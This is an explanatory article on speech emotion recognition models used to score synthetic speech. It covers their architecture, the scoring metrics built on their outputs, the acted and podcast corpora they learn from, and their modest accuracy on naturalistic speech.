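# Speech emotion recognition models as automatic judges of synthetic speech

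## What is a speech emotion recognizer, and why use one to judge a synthetic voice?

A speech emotion recognition model, or *recognizer*, is a program that estimates the emotion in a speech recording. Engineers develop recognizers mainly so that machines can respond better to the people who talk to them. Developers of synthetic voices have since started running recognizers on machine-made speech and treating the output as a score for how that speech sounds.

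"I'm sorry for your loss" offers condolence when spoken slowly and softly, but sounds callous when spoken quickly and brightly. Software that reads only the text cannot tell the two apart, because the words are the same. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the shorter example of "Really?", which can express surprise or doubt. The difference lies in the *delivery*, meaning how the words are spoken. Much of delivery is *prosody*, the pitch, loudness, timing and emphasis of speech. A company whose automated voice speaks to bereaved customers would want to know which version of the condolence its system produces.

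### Two ways of describing emotion

*Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes the two dominant formats for a recognizer's output. A *classifier* picks from a list of named categories, such as happy or sad, while a *regressor* predicts ratings on continuous scales, usually three. *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) defines *valence* as how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, *arousal* as a range from calm to agitated, and *dominance* as the degree of control or power that goes with the emotion.

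The two formats overlap, because psychologists have long mapped named emotions onto regions of a plane whose axes are valence and arousal, most famously in James Russell's circumplex model. Anger has low valence and high arousal, while sadness is low in both. According to *ICASSP 2023 Multiview Learning Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023), researchers often leave out dominance because it correlates strongly with arousal.

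Neither format includes "gentle" as a possible output. For the gentle condolence, a classifier might return "sad" or "neutral", and a regressor would probably return a low arousal rating. Whoever uses the score has to decide what pattern of outputs would count as gentle.

### From waveform to rating

Most current recognizers share one basic design. One example whose parts are public is the regressor that Wagner and colleagues released through their company, audEERING. Suppose the condolence lasts four seconds.

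The recording is a waveform of 16,000 numbers per second, or 64,000 in all. Software first rescales these numbers to a standard average and spread, which removes the clip's overall volume but keeps the rises and falls within it. Seven convolutional layers, which detect short local patterns, then convert the waveform into one list of 512 numbers for every 20 milliseconds, or about 200 lists for the clip. A stack of transformer layers updates each list using the others, so the numbers for the last word can reflect how the sentence began. These layers output a series of *frame features*, each 1,024 numbers long.

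The model then averages the frame features over time to get a single list of 1,024 numbers, called an *embedding*, that represents the whole clip. The last component is a small output head, with one hidden layer and one output layer, that turns the embedding into three numbers for arousal, dominance and valence, each between roughly 0 and 1. A classifier's head instead has one output per emotion and converts those outputs into probabilities.

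The regressor returns ratings for any audio. In the documentation for audEERING's *Model for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition based on Wav2vec 2.0*, the example input is one second of digital silence, and the model returns 0.55 for arousal, 0.61 for dominance and 0.40 for valence.

The layers below the head, called the *encoder*, acquire most of their abilities before they are trained on any emotion labels. During *pretraining*, the training program hides stretches of audio, and the encoder learns to identify the missing content from its surroundings. The version that performed best in the tests by Wagner and colleagues was pretrained on about 63,000 hours of unlabelled English, mostly audiobooks with some telephone speech. *Fine-tuning* then adjusted the transformer layers and the new head to match listeners' ratings of podcast clips, using only 62 hours of training recordings.

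On podcast clips held back from training, the model's predictions agreed with listeners' ratings better for arousal (about 0.74) than for valence (about 0.64), on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the agreement on valence came from the words. When Wagner and colleagues had a text-to-speech program read the podcast transcripts, which removed the original speakers' delivery, the valence predictions still agreed with the original ratings at 0.43. A regressor like this might therefore rate the bright condolence as somewhat unpleasant simply because the sentence mentions a loss, which is a problem when the regressor is meant to judge delivery.

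### The two families most used as judges

Any automatic model becomes a *judge* when people use its output to score generated speech. Most automatic judging of emotion relies on two families of recognizer.

One is emotion2vec, which Ge and colleagues call the most powerful and widely used open recognizer. The original emotion2vec is an encoder trained without labels on emotional speech to imitate the internal representations of an older speech model. Its developers then fine-tuned a series of classifiers, *emotion2vec+*, with nine possible outputs: angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, neutral, sad, surprised, other and unknown. The smallest release, called seed, used 201 hours of academic recordings. The base version used 4,788 hours and the large one 42,526, both with pseudo-labels, which a model assigned and the developers filtered. Users can take either the category or the embedding from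 these models, but the embedding is now more commonly used to compare a synthetic clip with a human one.

The other family is the audEERING regressor, built on an encoder called wav2vec 2.0. It is popular both for its accuracy and because it gives graded ratings, which let a developer compare how agitated two clips sound even when both would receive the label "angry".

### How a synthesizer produces the speech

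A *synthesizer* is a system that generates speech from text, from another voice or as a reply in conversation. Ge and colleagues describe recent synthesizers as typically working in three stages. First, a language model predicts a sequence of *speech tokens*, which are codes from a fixed set that each represent a short piece of speech. A second model then converts the tokens into a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. This model usually uses flow matching, which starts with random noise and changes it step by step towards a spectrogram that fits both the tokens and a short reference recording of the desired voice. Finally, a *vocoder* turns the spectrogram into a waveform.

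The Alibaba system described in *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 tokens per second of speech, so the four-second condolence takes 100. The number of tokens fixes how long the sentence lasts, so the language model determines part of the delivery before any sound exists. The tokens also carry some emotional information, because the developers trained the component that defines them on emotion recognition, alongside tasks such as transcription. Users can steer the system with written instructions covering more than 100 speaking styles, including "compassionate" and "empathetic", but the emotion2vec+ classifiers have no category for either.

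The design is still changing. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the CosyVoice line to its successor, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, which halves the rate to 12.5 tokens per second but chooses each token from 59,049 codes instead of CosyVoice 3's 6,561. The new model also passes the language model's internal states to the spectrogram stage in place of the tokens. Other synthesizers, such as F5-TTS, generate the continuous acoustic signal directly, without predicting speech tokens. In all these cases, a recognizer used as a judge receives only the final waveform and has to cope with whatever traces each design leaves there.

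### Listening tests and their cost

The standard way to evaluate a synthetic voice is to play it to people. In the most common test, listeners rate single clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average is the *mean opinion score*, or MOS. *TTSDS2* (2025) also describes a comparative version in which listeners hear two clips and rate one against the other from −3 to +3, which helps when several systems score near the top of the ordinary scale. A high score for naturalness is weak evidence that a voice conveyed the right emotion, so researchers who care about emotion have to ask listeners about it separately.

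*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends that every paper on speech synthesis include a listening test or justify its absence, since people are the usual end users. But listeners are an imperfect standard. *Position* (2025), a critique of current evaluation practice, points out that ratings shift with playback conditions, context and even the listener's mood, and that good systems now score close together at the top of the MOS scale.

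The larger obstacle is time. *The State Of TTS* (2025) found that listeners needed 42 seconds per clip in a MUSHRA test, where people rate several versions of a sentence against a reference, and 24 seconds when they only had to decide whether a voice was human. At the faster rate, judging a million clips once each would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time listening. According to figures published with audEERING's *MobileNetV4*, the audEERING regressor needs 0.67 seconds on an ordinary processor to score ten seconds of audio, so a million such clips would take one processor about eight days. MobileNetV4, a smaller model that imitates the regressor, needs 7 milliseconds per clip and would finish in about two hours, but its agreement with listeners on valence is 0.50, compared with 0.64 for the regressor.

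Developers therefore use human listeners sparingly. In their work on *HPRO*, a method for training emotional synthesizers, Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people rate 90 utterances to compare the finished system with four competitors. They used only automatic scores to find out which training stages had helped.

### The 2012 proposal

The idea of using a recognizer to judge synthetic speech dates back to at least 2010. In *Learning with Synthesized Speech for Automatic Emotion Recognition*, Schuller and Burkhardt mainly studied synthetic speech as training material, but they also trained a recognizer on human recordings and tested it on synthetic speech. They noted that the result could serve as an "out-of-the-box" measure of the synthesizer's emotional quality. The recognizer chose among four emotions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. It correctly identified between 43%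 and 54% of the synthetic clips, depending on the synthesizer and the training recordings, but it hardly ever recognized anger.

Two years later, Steidl, Polzehl and colleagues made the measure their main proposal in *Emotion Identification for Evaluation of Synthesized Emotional Speech* and compared it with human listeners. They trained a recognizer on a German database in which ten actors speak sentences with emotionally neutral wording in seven emotions. They then built five synthetic voices, each closer to the recordings than the last. Two generated everything from text, two copied the timing of the actors' speech, and the last took the recordings apart and reassembled them. In each pair, one voice also received a label stating the intended emotion. Fifteen listeners chose among the seven emotions for 35 clips from each voice and 35 of the original recordings.

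| Voice | Listeners, 35 clips | Recognizer, same 35 clips | Recognizer, all 466 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15.6% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Text only, with emotion label | 17.5% | 17.1% | 29.0% |
| Copied timing | 61.5% | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Copied timing, with emotion label | 61.0% | 74.2% | 71.5% |
| Reassembled recordings | 79.8% | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| Original actors | 87.7% | 82.8% | 83.7% |

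The broad ranking was the same for listeners and the recognizer, and Steidl and colleagues concluded that recognizers could at least track improvements during development, if not give final verdicts. This would save listening time, since even their small test had taken more than eight hours at 9.5 seconds per judgment. But adding the emotion label to the voice with copied timing made no difference to listeners, while it raised the recognizer's accuracy by 11 points on the same clips. With 35 clips, that gap could be chance. On the full set, however, the label again raised the recognizer's accuracy, and by more for the text-only voice. Conditions were also unusually favourable, since the synthesizers and the recognizer had learned from the same database of the same actors.

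The proposal assumes, as Steidl and colleagues stated openly, that a synthesizer is good at emotion if a recognizer trained on human voices correctly identifies the intended emotion. For this to hold, the cues the recognizer learned from human recordings must mean the same thing in synthetic speech, and listeners must rely on them too. Fourteen years later, Ge and colleagues described the first of these conditions as a widespread belief that nobody had rigorously validated. The rest of the evidence on recognizers as judges largely tests whether the proposal's assumption holds.

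### Comparing, monitoring and training

How much accuracy a judge needs depends on what people do with its scores. Most often, developers use the scores to compare several systems, or several versions of one, on the same sentences, and keep the one with the best average. *The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the de facto standard for emotion is *emotion similarity*, which measures how close the embedding of a generated clip is to that of a reference recording. Errors on individual clips do limited damage to these comparisons, as long as they affect all the systems alike. A recognizer that favours one system's style of sound is a more serious problem, because developers may discard the better version before any listener has heard it.

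In monitoring, an operator runs the recognizer on the speech a voice service produces for customers and looks for clips whose delivery does not suit the situation, such as condolences spoken in a cheerful voice. Averaging over many clips offers less protection against the recognizer's errors here, because each clip is flagged or passed individually.

The third use is training, where the judge becomes a *reward model* and the synthesizer is adjusted to raise the scores it receives. Du and colleagues included emotion recognition among the rewards for CosyVoice 3, using a model that reads speech tokens directly, so training does not require generating audio at every step. Nie and colleagues used both families of recognizer, with emotion categories from emotion2vec+ large and word-by-word ratings from the audEERING regressor. They reported scores of the same two kinds as evidence that the training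 had worked. This use demands the most of a recognizer, because training pushes the synthesizer towards anything that raises the score, including sounds that no listener would take for emotion.

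## How is a generated clip turned into an emotion score?

A recognizer returns a label, a set of probabilities, three ratings or an embedding. Researchers have to choose a rule that turns this output into a score, with higher numbers for better clips. They use several rules, which need different inputs and can rank the same clips differently even with the same recognizer.

Suppose a clinic's automated voice has to sound happy when it says "The scan is clear", and a synthesizer produces two versions. One is restrained, and a classifier gives it a probability of 0.55 for happy and 0.45 for neutral. The other is exaggerated, like a children's television presenter, and gets 0.95 for happy and 0.05 for neutral. Most patients would presumably prefer the restrained version, even though it gets the lower probability for happy.

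### Accuracy on the target emotion

The simplest rule checks whether the classifier's most probable emotion is the one the developer asked for. Each clip scores 1 or 0, and *accuracy* is the average:

accuracy = (number of clips whose top label is the target) ÷ (number of clips)

The rule needs a classifier and a target label for each clip. Both versions of the clinic's sentence score 1, because happy is the most probable label for both. The score doesn't depend on how high the top probability is, and with nine possible labels it can be as low as 0.12.

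Accuracy is a common measure for synthesizers that are told which emotion to express. In *EMORL-TTS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran emotion2vec+ large on 500 clips from each of five systems and reported accuracies between 0.63 and 0.88. CV3-Eval, the benchmark that Du and colleagues published with CosyVoice 3, uses the same classifier. Its emotion test gives a synthesizer a happy, sad or angry recording and a new sentence to speak in the same manner. Some of the sentences suit the emotion and others are unrelated to it.

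Accuracy was mostly lower when the sentence did not suit the emotion. For F5-TTS it dropped from 0.52 to 0.28 on sadness, and for the larger CosyVoice 3 model from 0.86 to 0.64 on happiness. Du and colleagues conclude that synthesizers infer the tone mainly from the text. That may well be right, but a classifier that picked up some emotion from the words would produce a similar drop even if the delivery stayed the same.

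Accuracy also can't show further improvement once a system reaches the top of the scale. *FunAudioLLM* (2024) describes a test of the first CosyVoice with 100 sentences per emotion, all worded to match the emotion. With an instruction to sound sad, accuracy on the sad sentences rose from 0.45 to 0.98. Accuracy on the happy sentences was 1.00 with or without an instruction to sound happy, so the test could not show whether the instruction made those clips sound any happier.

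Uneven test sets cause a different problem. If 90 clips are neutral and 10 are sad, a classifier that always answers "neutral" is right 90% of the time. *Unweighted average recall* corrects for this by working out the share of correct answers for each emotion separately and then averaging the shares:

UAR = (1 ÷ C) × Σ (correct clips of emotion j ÷ all clips of emotion j)

Here C is the number of emotions, and the always-neutral classifier scores only 50%. The VoicePrivacy Challenge 2024, a competition for systems that disguise a speaker's identity, used this measure to check whether the disguised speech kept the speaker's emotion (Nguyen, Bäckström and Martin, 2026, *Analysis of embedding-based emotional preservation metrics for voice conversion models*).

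### Probability of the target emotion

A developer who wants a graded score can keep the probability and ignore the label. The *target probability* is 0.55 for the restrained clip and 0.95 for the exaggerated one. Many training methods use its natural logarithm instead:

log score = ln p(target)

The log score is 0 when the classifier is certain of the target, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The restrained clip scores −0.60 and the exaggerated clip −0.05. Exaggeration therefore raises the log score by 0.55 points but leaves accuracy unchanged, because accuracy counts both clips as correct. This matters most when the score is used as a training reward, as in CosyVoice 3. The log score is also more sensitive to changes at low probabilities, so raising a bad clip's probability from 0.05 to about 0.09 adds as much to the score as raising it from 0.55 to 0.95.

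The probability measures how clearly the clip falls under "happy" rather than the other labels, according to the classifier's training data. A quietly happy clip could in principle get 0.95. In practice, an exaggerated clip is usually easier to tell apart from neutral, so the probability is easy to mistake for a measure of how happy the clip sounds.

Some classifiers give almost only extreme probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the outputs of the classifier behind the VoicePrivacy measure and found tight clusters, even for clips it had labelled wrongly. They interpreted this as overconfidence. With such a classifier, the target emotion's probability adds little to the predicted label. A second classifier, trained on podcasts, gave more widely spread outputs.

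Nguyen and colleagues also proposed comparing the full set of probabilities before and after a system has altered a recording. With p for the original and q for the altered version, two of their measures are:

Euclidean distance = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

The distance and the divergence are both 0 when nothing has changed. If the restrained clip were the original and the exaggerated clip the altered version, the distance would be 0.57 and the divergence 0.69, so the same exaggeration that raised the log score would count as damage. These measures don't require emotion labels, but they require an original whose delivery is already right, and the classifier's mistakes on either recording carry over into them.

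For blended emotions there is no single target. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEmo*, who steer synthesizers by adjusting their internal states, take the target from the votes of several listeners. If two listeners hear happiness in a recording and one hears sadness, the target is two thirds happy and one third sad. They then check whether the classifier puts the emotions in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

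ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here, n is the number of emotions and d is the difference between an emotion's two ranks. The formula assumes no ties. They also report how often the main emotion shows the largest relative rise in probability, which they call the dominant-hit rate.

On CREMA-D, a set of acted English recordings, CosyVoice 2 scored a target probability of 0.200 and a rank correlation of 0.111 when given a written instruction describing the blend of emotions. With the stronger of two steering settings, it scored 0.149 and 0.209. The instruction moved the speech further towards the requested emotions, but steering matched the requested proportions more closely, so which method ranks higher depends on the metric.

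### Similarity to a reference recording

Emotion similarity dispenses with labels altogether. It needs a reference recording with the desired delivery, perhaps a nurse giving good news, and compares the embeddings of the two clips by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the embeddings, the dot means multiplying them number by number and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of a. The result, called cosine similarity, lies between −1 and 1. Tsai and colleagues cite 16 recent papers on text-to-speech and seven on emotional voice conversion that use it.

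Emotion similarity is popular partly because it is convenient. *VERSA* (Shi, Shim and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit with 65 measures for generated speech and audio, and emotion similarity is among those whose reference need not contain the same content. A developer supplies two lists of recordings and gets one number per pair. According to VERSA's documentation, the default encoder is the base version of emotion2vec, a score above 0.7 means "very similar emotional expression", and a score below 0.2 means very different expression.

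By the guide's thresholds, almost any two clips of human speech would count as very similar in emotion. Tsai and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of clips from each of six collections of human speech, and the raw emotion2vec similarities consistently fell between 0.92 and 0.98.

The reason is that all the embeddings share a large common component. Suppose, for illustration, that embeddings had only two numbers, and that the nurse's happy recording came out as (10, 1) and a sad one as (10, −1). Their similarity is 99 ÷ 101, or 0.98, because the shared 10 swamps the difference. Tsai and colleagues therefore subtract the average embedding of the whole collection, μ, before comparing:

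centred similarity = ((a − μ) · (b − μ)) ÷ (|a − μ| × |b − μ|)

Subtracting an average of (10, 0) turns the happy and sad recordings into (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their similarity drops to −1. Centring spreads the scores out, but it makes each score depend on which other clips were in the collection. It cannot remove the embedding's information about the speaker's voice and the words, so a clip may score well because it sounds like the same person.

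No similarity level therefore counts as good in general. Nie and colleagues report similarities between 0.53 and 0.67 for five synthesizers, while Wang and colleagues report values from 0.82 to 0.92 on IEMOCAP, a set of recorded dialogues between actors. The higher values do not show that the second group's speech was more faithful, because similarities are comparable only when the encoder, processing and recordings are the same.

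### Distance between ratings

A regressor places each clip at a point in a space with three axes, so developers can measure how far apart two points lie. The distance from neutral speech often stands for the intensity of the emotion:

distance = √((A − A₀)² + (D − D₀)² + (V − V₀)²)

A, D and V are the clip's arousal, dominance and valence, and A₀, D₀ and V₀ are the ratings of typical neutral speech. No reference recording is necessary, but someone has to choose the neutral point. Listeners rated the podcast clips used to train many regressors from 1 to 7, and the regressor rescales those ratings to between 0 and 1, according to *Cross-speaker Emotion Transfer by Manipulating Speech Style Latents* (2023). On the original scale, Li and colleagues' neutral point is (3.85, 4.26, 3.91), close to the midpoint of 4 on every axis.

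Suppose neutral is (4, 4, 4) and the restrained "The scan is clear" gets 5 for arousal, 5 for dominance and 5.5 for valence. Its distance from neutral is √(1 + 1 + 2.25), or 2.06. An irritated reading of the same sentence might get 5, 5 and 2.5, which is also 2.06 from neutral. Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so distance alone cannot separate a pleasant delivery from an unpleasant one. Li and colleagues therefore check the emotion category with a classifier and use the distance only to sort clips into weak, medium and strong.

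A clip with no emotion can also score some distance from neutral. The audEERING regressor's ratings for digital silence convert to about 4.3, 4.6 and 3.4, which is 0.9 from the midpoint, or more than 40% of the happy clip's distance. Dominance also usually rises and falls with arousal, so a livelier voice tends to move the clip along both axes at once, and the formula therefore gives arousal more weight than pleasantness.

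An alternative is to report each scale separately. *Cross-speaker Emotion Transfer by Manipulating Speech Style Latents* averages the ratings of 50 clips at each intensity setting of a synthesizer. Arousal rose with intensity for happy and angry speech but fell for sad speech. A single distance would have hidden this difference.

Another option is to measure the distance to a chosen target instead of to neutral. If the target is the restrained happy clip, the irritated reading lies 3 points away. Wang and colleagues measure the distance in arousal and valence between the emotion of a sentence's text and that of its recorded delivery. A large distance means that the voice contradicts the words, and they use such recordings as the hard cases when they test synthesizers.

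### Agreement word by word

A single rating per clip averages out any change within the sentence. A voice that begins flatly and brightens on "clear" may get the same rating as one that is mildly cheerful throughout. *Laugh Now Cry Later* (2024) tracks such changes by running a regressor on half-second windows that start every quarter of a second. A four-second clip then yields 15 pairs of arousal and valence values. That system uses the values to control a synthesizer, but they could also serve as a score.

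Nie and colleagues rate emotion word by word instead of in fixed windows. A forced aligner first matches the transcript to the audio to find where each word starts and ends. The audEERING regressor then rates each word together with the one before and the one after, so the ratings also reflect the transitions between words. This gives a series of ratings for each of valence, arousal and dominance.

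To compare a generated series x with a reference series y, they calculate the *concordance correlation coefficient*, or CCC:

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) ÷ (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

The covariance, cov, measures how much the two series rise and fall together, and the variance, var, measures how much each one varies. A CCC of 1 means the series are identical, and 0 means there is no agreement between them.

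The more familiar Pearson correlation measures only how closely two series follow a straight-line relation. Suppose the reference reading of "The scan is clear" has valence ratings of 4, 4, 6 and 6, and the generated clip gets 5, 5, 7 and 7. The pattern is the same, so the Pearson correlation is 1. But every generated rating is one point too high. The covariance, both variances and the squared difference between the means all equal 1, so the CCC is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The CCC also falls when the generated delivery varies too little. Ratings of 4.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 5.5 have the right average and pattern, but their CCC is only 0.8.

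Concordance is a stricter test than correlation. Wagner and colleagues used it to compare their regressor's ratings with those of listeners, with one rating per clip. Using it to compare word-level scores requires a reference recording of the same sentence and an accurate alignment. It also penalizes any departure from the reference scores, although an actor could stress a different word and sound just as happy.

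The score can also be misleading for evenly delivered sentences. If the reference ratings were 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.1, a generated clip rated a tenth of a point higher on every word would score only 0.33. Few listeners would notice that difference on a seven-point scale, but it lowers the score sharply because it is large relative to the variation in the ratings.

In practice, even good copies of human recordings score well below 1. Nie and colleagues rebuilt audio from the speech tokens of the original recordings, and the rebuilt audio had a word-level CCC of 0.570 and an emotion similarity of 0.775. Their own synthesizer scored 0.339 and 0.672, which are better judged against those ceilings than against 1.

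### From single clips to a system's average

Most published figures are averages over clips. VERSA accordingly has one program that scores each clip and another that combines the results into a report. How a developer combines the scores can decide which system wins. Suppose synthesizer A produces nine clips with a target-emotion probability of 0.95 and one with 0.01, while synthesizer B produces ten clips with 0.60. A has the higher mean probability (0.856 against 0.60), but B has more clips in which the target emotion ranks first (ten against nine), since any probability above one half is enough to rank first.

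| Invented example | Synthesizer A | Synthesizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Average target probability | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Average log score | −0.51 | −0.51 |

B has higher accuracy, A has a higher average probability, and the two tie on log score. For a clinic, the one failure may matter more than any of these averages.

Real results also show rankings that reverse when the measure changes. When Wang and colleagues steered the synthesizer IndexTTS2 on the IEMOCAP dialogues, the setting with the highest target probability (0.315) had the lowest similarity (0.824) of the six they tried. Without emotion control, the probability was only 0.187, but the similarity was 0.885. To explain a similar pattern with CosyVoice 2, they suggest that the emotion in those dialogues is subtle and that strong control overshoots it. In tests by Nie and colleagues, IndexTTS2 scored higher than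 CosyVoice 3 on word-level concordance (0.293 to 0.275) but lower on emotion similarity (0.526 to 0.611).

Averaging reduces random error, though often by less than one would think from the tables. Li and colleagues' synthesizer reached an accuracy of 0.88 on its 500 clips, against 0.85 for the best competitor. If these were independent samples from two equally good systems, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. Testing more clips would show whether one system is actually better.

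*The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (2026) instead asks entrants to predict listeners' ratings, so each score estimates how well people think a clip matches the intended emotion. The organizers collected emotional speech from 13 synthesizers and had four to nine listeners rate each clip from 1 to 5.

Whether a score agrees with people also depends on the level of averaging. Nguyen and colleagues compared their measures with listeners' average ratings of six voice-disguising systems. A measure can rank the six averages correctly and still be wrong about many individual clips.

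## What did recognizers learn from actors, and does it carry over to ordinary speech?

A recognizer's score depends on which sounds it has learned to connect with each emotion from a *corpus*, a collection of recordings with emotion labels. For an *acted corpus*, researchers tell speakers which emotion to perform. For a *naturalistic corpus*, they collect speech made without such instructions, such as podcasts, and listeners label the emotion afterwards. According to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), developers have built and tested most existing recognizers on controlled or semi-controlled recordings, often with acted emotions.

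### Emotion performed to order

Acted datasets usually have every actor speak the same few neutrally worded sentences in every emotion. In CREMA-D, 91 actors say "It's eleven o'clock" and eleven other sentences in six emotions. RAVDESS uses only two sentences. TESS has a single carrier phrase, "Say the word …", which two women complete with 200 different words. IEMOCAP instead has ten actors perform scripted and improvised scenes in pairs, and listeners then label the emotion in each turn.

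| Corpus | Speakers | What they say | Emotions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91 | 12 sentences | 6 | 7,442 clips |
| RAVDESS | 24 | 2 sentences | 8 | 7,356 files, including song and video |
| TESS | 2 | 1 carrier phrase, 200 words | 7 | 2,800 clips |
| IEMOCAP | 10 | Scripted and improvised dialogue | Usually 4 in tests | About 12 hours |
| MSP-Podcast 2.0 (naturalistic) | 3,641 identified | Whatever came up | 8 | 267,905 clips, 409 hours |

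Having actors repeat a fixed sentence in different emotions isolates delivery. When one actor says "It's eleven o'clock" angrily and then sadly, the words, the voice and the microphone stay the same, so a classifier can tell the clips apart only by how the actor spoke. In recordings of real phone calls, angry callers talk about refunds and bereaved ones about funerals, so a classifier could learn the topics instead. In *Perception and classification of emotions in nonsense speech*, Parada-Cabaleiro, Batliner and colleagues (2023) removed meaning altogether by choosing recordings in which actors say "Ne kal ibam soud molen!", which means nothing in any language.

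The same design encourages strong performances. An actor reading a sentence about the time has no reason to be angry, and the words don't convey anger, so the voice has to convey all of it. In *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) warn that actors given set sentences often produce exaggerated or stereotypical expressions. A classifier trained on these expressions may learn to associate sadness with sobbing and anger with shouting.

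Actors can also fall short, however. The emotion labels that Tsai and colleagues used for CREMA-D look very different from the instructions the actors received:

| Emotion | Clips performed on instruction (approximate) | Clips with this label in the data of Tsai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 1,270 | 986 |
| Happy | 1,270 | 353 |
| Sad | 1,270 | 370 |
| Neutral | 1,090 | 3,897 |

The labels in the right-hand column presumably come from listeners' votes, since nobody asked the actors for nearly 4,000 neutral readings. If so, listeners recognized most of the anger but little of the happiness or sadness. A classifier trained on the actors' instructions will then get many "happy" examples that sound neutral to most people, while one trained on the votes will learn happiness from a few hundred clips, probably the most obvious performances.

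### Emotion found in podcasts

The largest naturalistic corpus in English is MSP-Podcast, which Busso and colleagues built over ten years from 6,007 podcasts, talk shows and lectures. Software cut the recordings into clips of 2.75 to 11 seconds and discarded those with music, noise or overlapping voices. This left millions of clips, most of them probably neutral.

Busso and colleagues used recognizers to find clips that were likely to be emotional, which avoided paying people to label large amounts of neutral speech. At least five people then labelled each clip. Each person chose one main emotion from a list of eight or typed in their own, ticked any other emotions they heard, and rated valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7. The main emotion with the most votes became the clip's label, and the average ratings became its scores on the three scales.

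In 2021, Busso and colleagues noticed signs of bots on the crowdsourcing platform used for labelling, including whole batches of clips marked "happy". They eventually removed 44,968 annotations by 430 workers and hired students to do the labelling instead. The students received weekly reports on how well they agreed with one another.

Even after the search for emotional clips, the classes are very uneven in size. The corpus has 79,117 neutral clips and 58,684 happy ones, but only 1,943 fearful ones. Another 48,180 have no winning label because the votes were tied. The ratings form a bell curve centered at or slightly above the middle of each scale, so a regressor trained on them gets few examples of extreme emotion.

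Actors also had some influence on MSP-Podcast. Some of the recognizers used to select its clips were trained on CREMA-D and IEMOCAP, so natural speech that resembled those performances may have been more likely to be included. Busso and colleagues tried to limit this effect by combining more than 48 selection criteria from different models. They also created a control set, Test 2, by labelling every usable clip from 117 podcasts without searching for emotion. About 46% of these clips are neutral, compared with 30% in the whole corpus.

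### How well recognizers do on podcasts

The best public comparison is a challenge held at Interspeech 2025, a speech technology conference. Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) describe the contest, which 93 teams entered, in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. The two tasks were to name the emotion in podcast clips and to predict the clips' ratings. The 3,200 test clips, 400 for each of the eight emotions, came from MSP-Podcast, and the organizers kept the labels secret.

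They ranked the classifiers by *macro-F1*. For each emotion, precision is the share of clips given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of clips deserving the label that receive it. The two combine into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average over the eight emotions, so fear counts as much as happiness. Random guessing on this test would score about 0.125.

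Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025, *MEDUSA*) built the winning classifier by combining 14 models, and it scored 0.432. Its accuracy was also 43%, so it chose the wrong emotion for more than half the clips. This was still clear progress over a similar challenge in 2024, where the best team scored only about 0.35 (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025, *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*).

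In the ratings task, Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, won with a combination of two systems. The organizers scored each system by its CCC with listeners' ratings:

| Scale | Organizers' baseline | Winning system |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.639 | 0.683 |
| Valence | 0.623 | 0.642 |
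| Dominance | 0.478 | 0.498 |
| Average | 0.580 | 0.608 |

These scores probably overstate how well the models judge delivery, because both winners also used the speaker's words. Twelve of the 14 models in the winning classifier took an automatic transcript as input. In the team's own tests, the best single model with a transcript scored 0.440, and the best without one scored 0.403. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that adding text to one of their models raised its agreement on valence from 0.700 to 0.733 on clips they had set aside.

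Training on acted speech doesn't fully explain the modest results, since the contestants trained their emotion models on podcasts. Ordinary speech is hard to label even for a recognizer that has learned from tens of thousands of examples of it. Recognizers usually score higher on acted speech, but those tests are often easier too. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, cite a reference accuracy of 72.8% on IEMOCAP, where researchers normally use four emotions instead of eight. Random guessing is right 25% of the time with four equally common emotions and 12.5% with eight, so the gap between 73% and 43% doesn't measure the effect of acting alone.

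Even the challenge results may be optimistic for everyday speech. Busso and colleagues trained a classifier on the podcast corpus and got a macro-F1 of 0.356 on the balanced challenge clips, but only 0.206 on Test 2, the control set. Its accuracy on Test 2 was 28%. Neutral clips make up 58% of the Test 2 clips with one of the eight labels, so always answering "neutral" would have been right twice as often. The classifier must also have assigned another emotion to at least half the clips that listeners had called neutral. An operator who used it to monitor a calm customer service voice would get many false alarms.

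Agreement between predicted and listener ratings, measured by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), fell too, from 0.72 on the main test set to 0.55 on Test 2 for both valence and arousal. Part of this drop may be due to the Test 2 clips themselves, because listeners agreed less about them and CCC tends to be lower when the ratings vary less.

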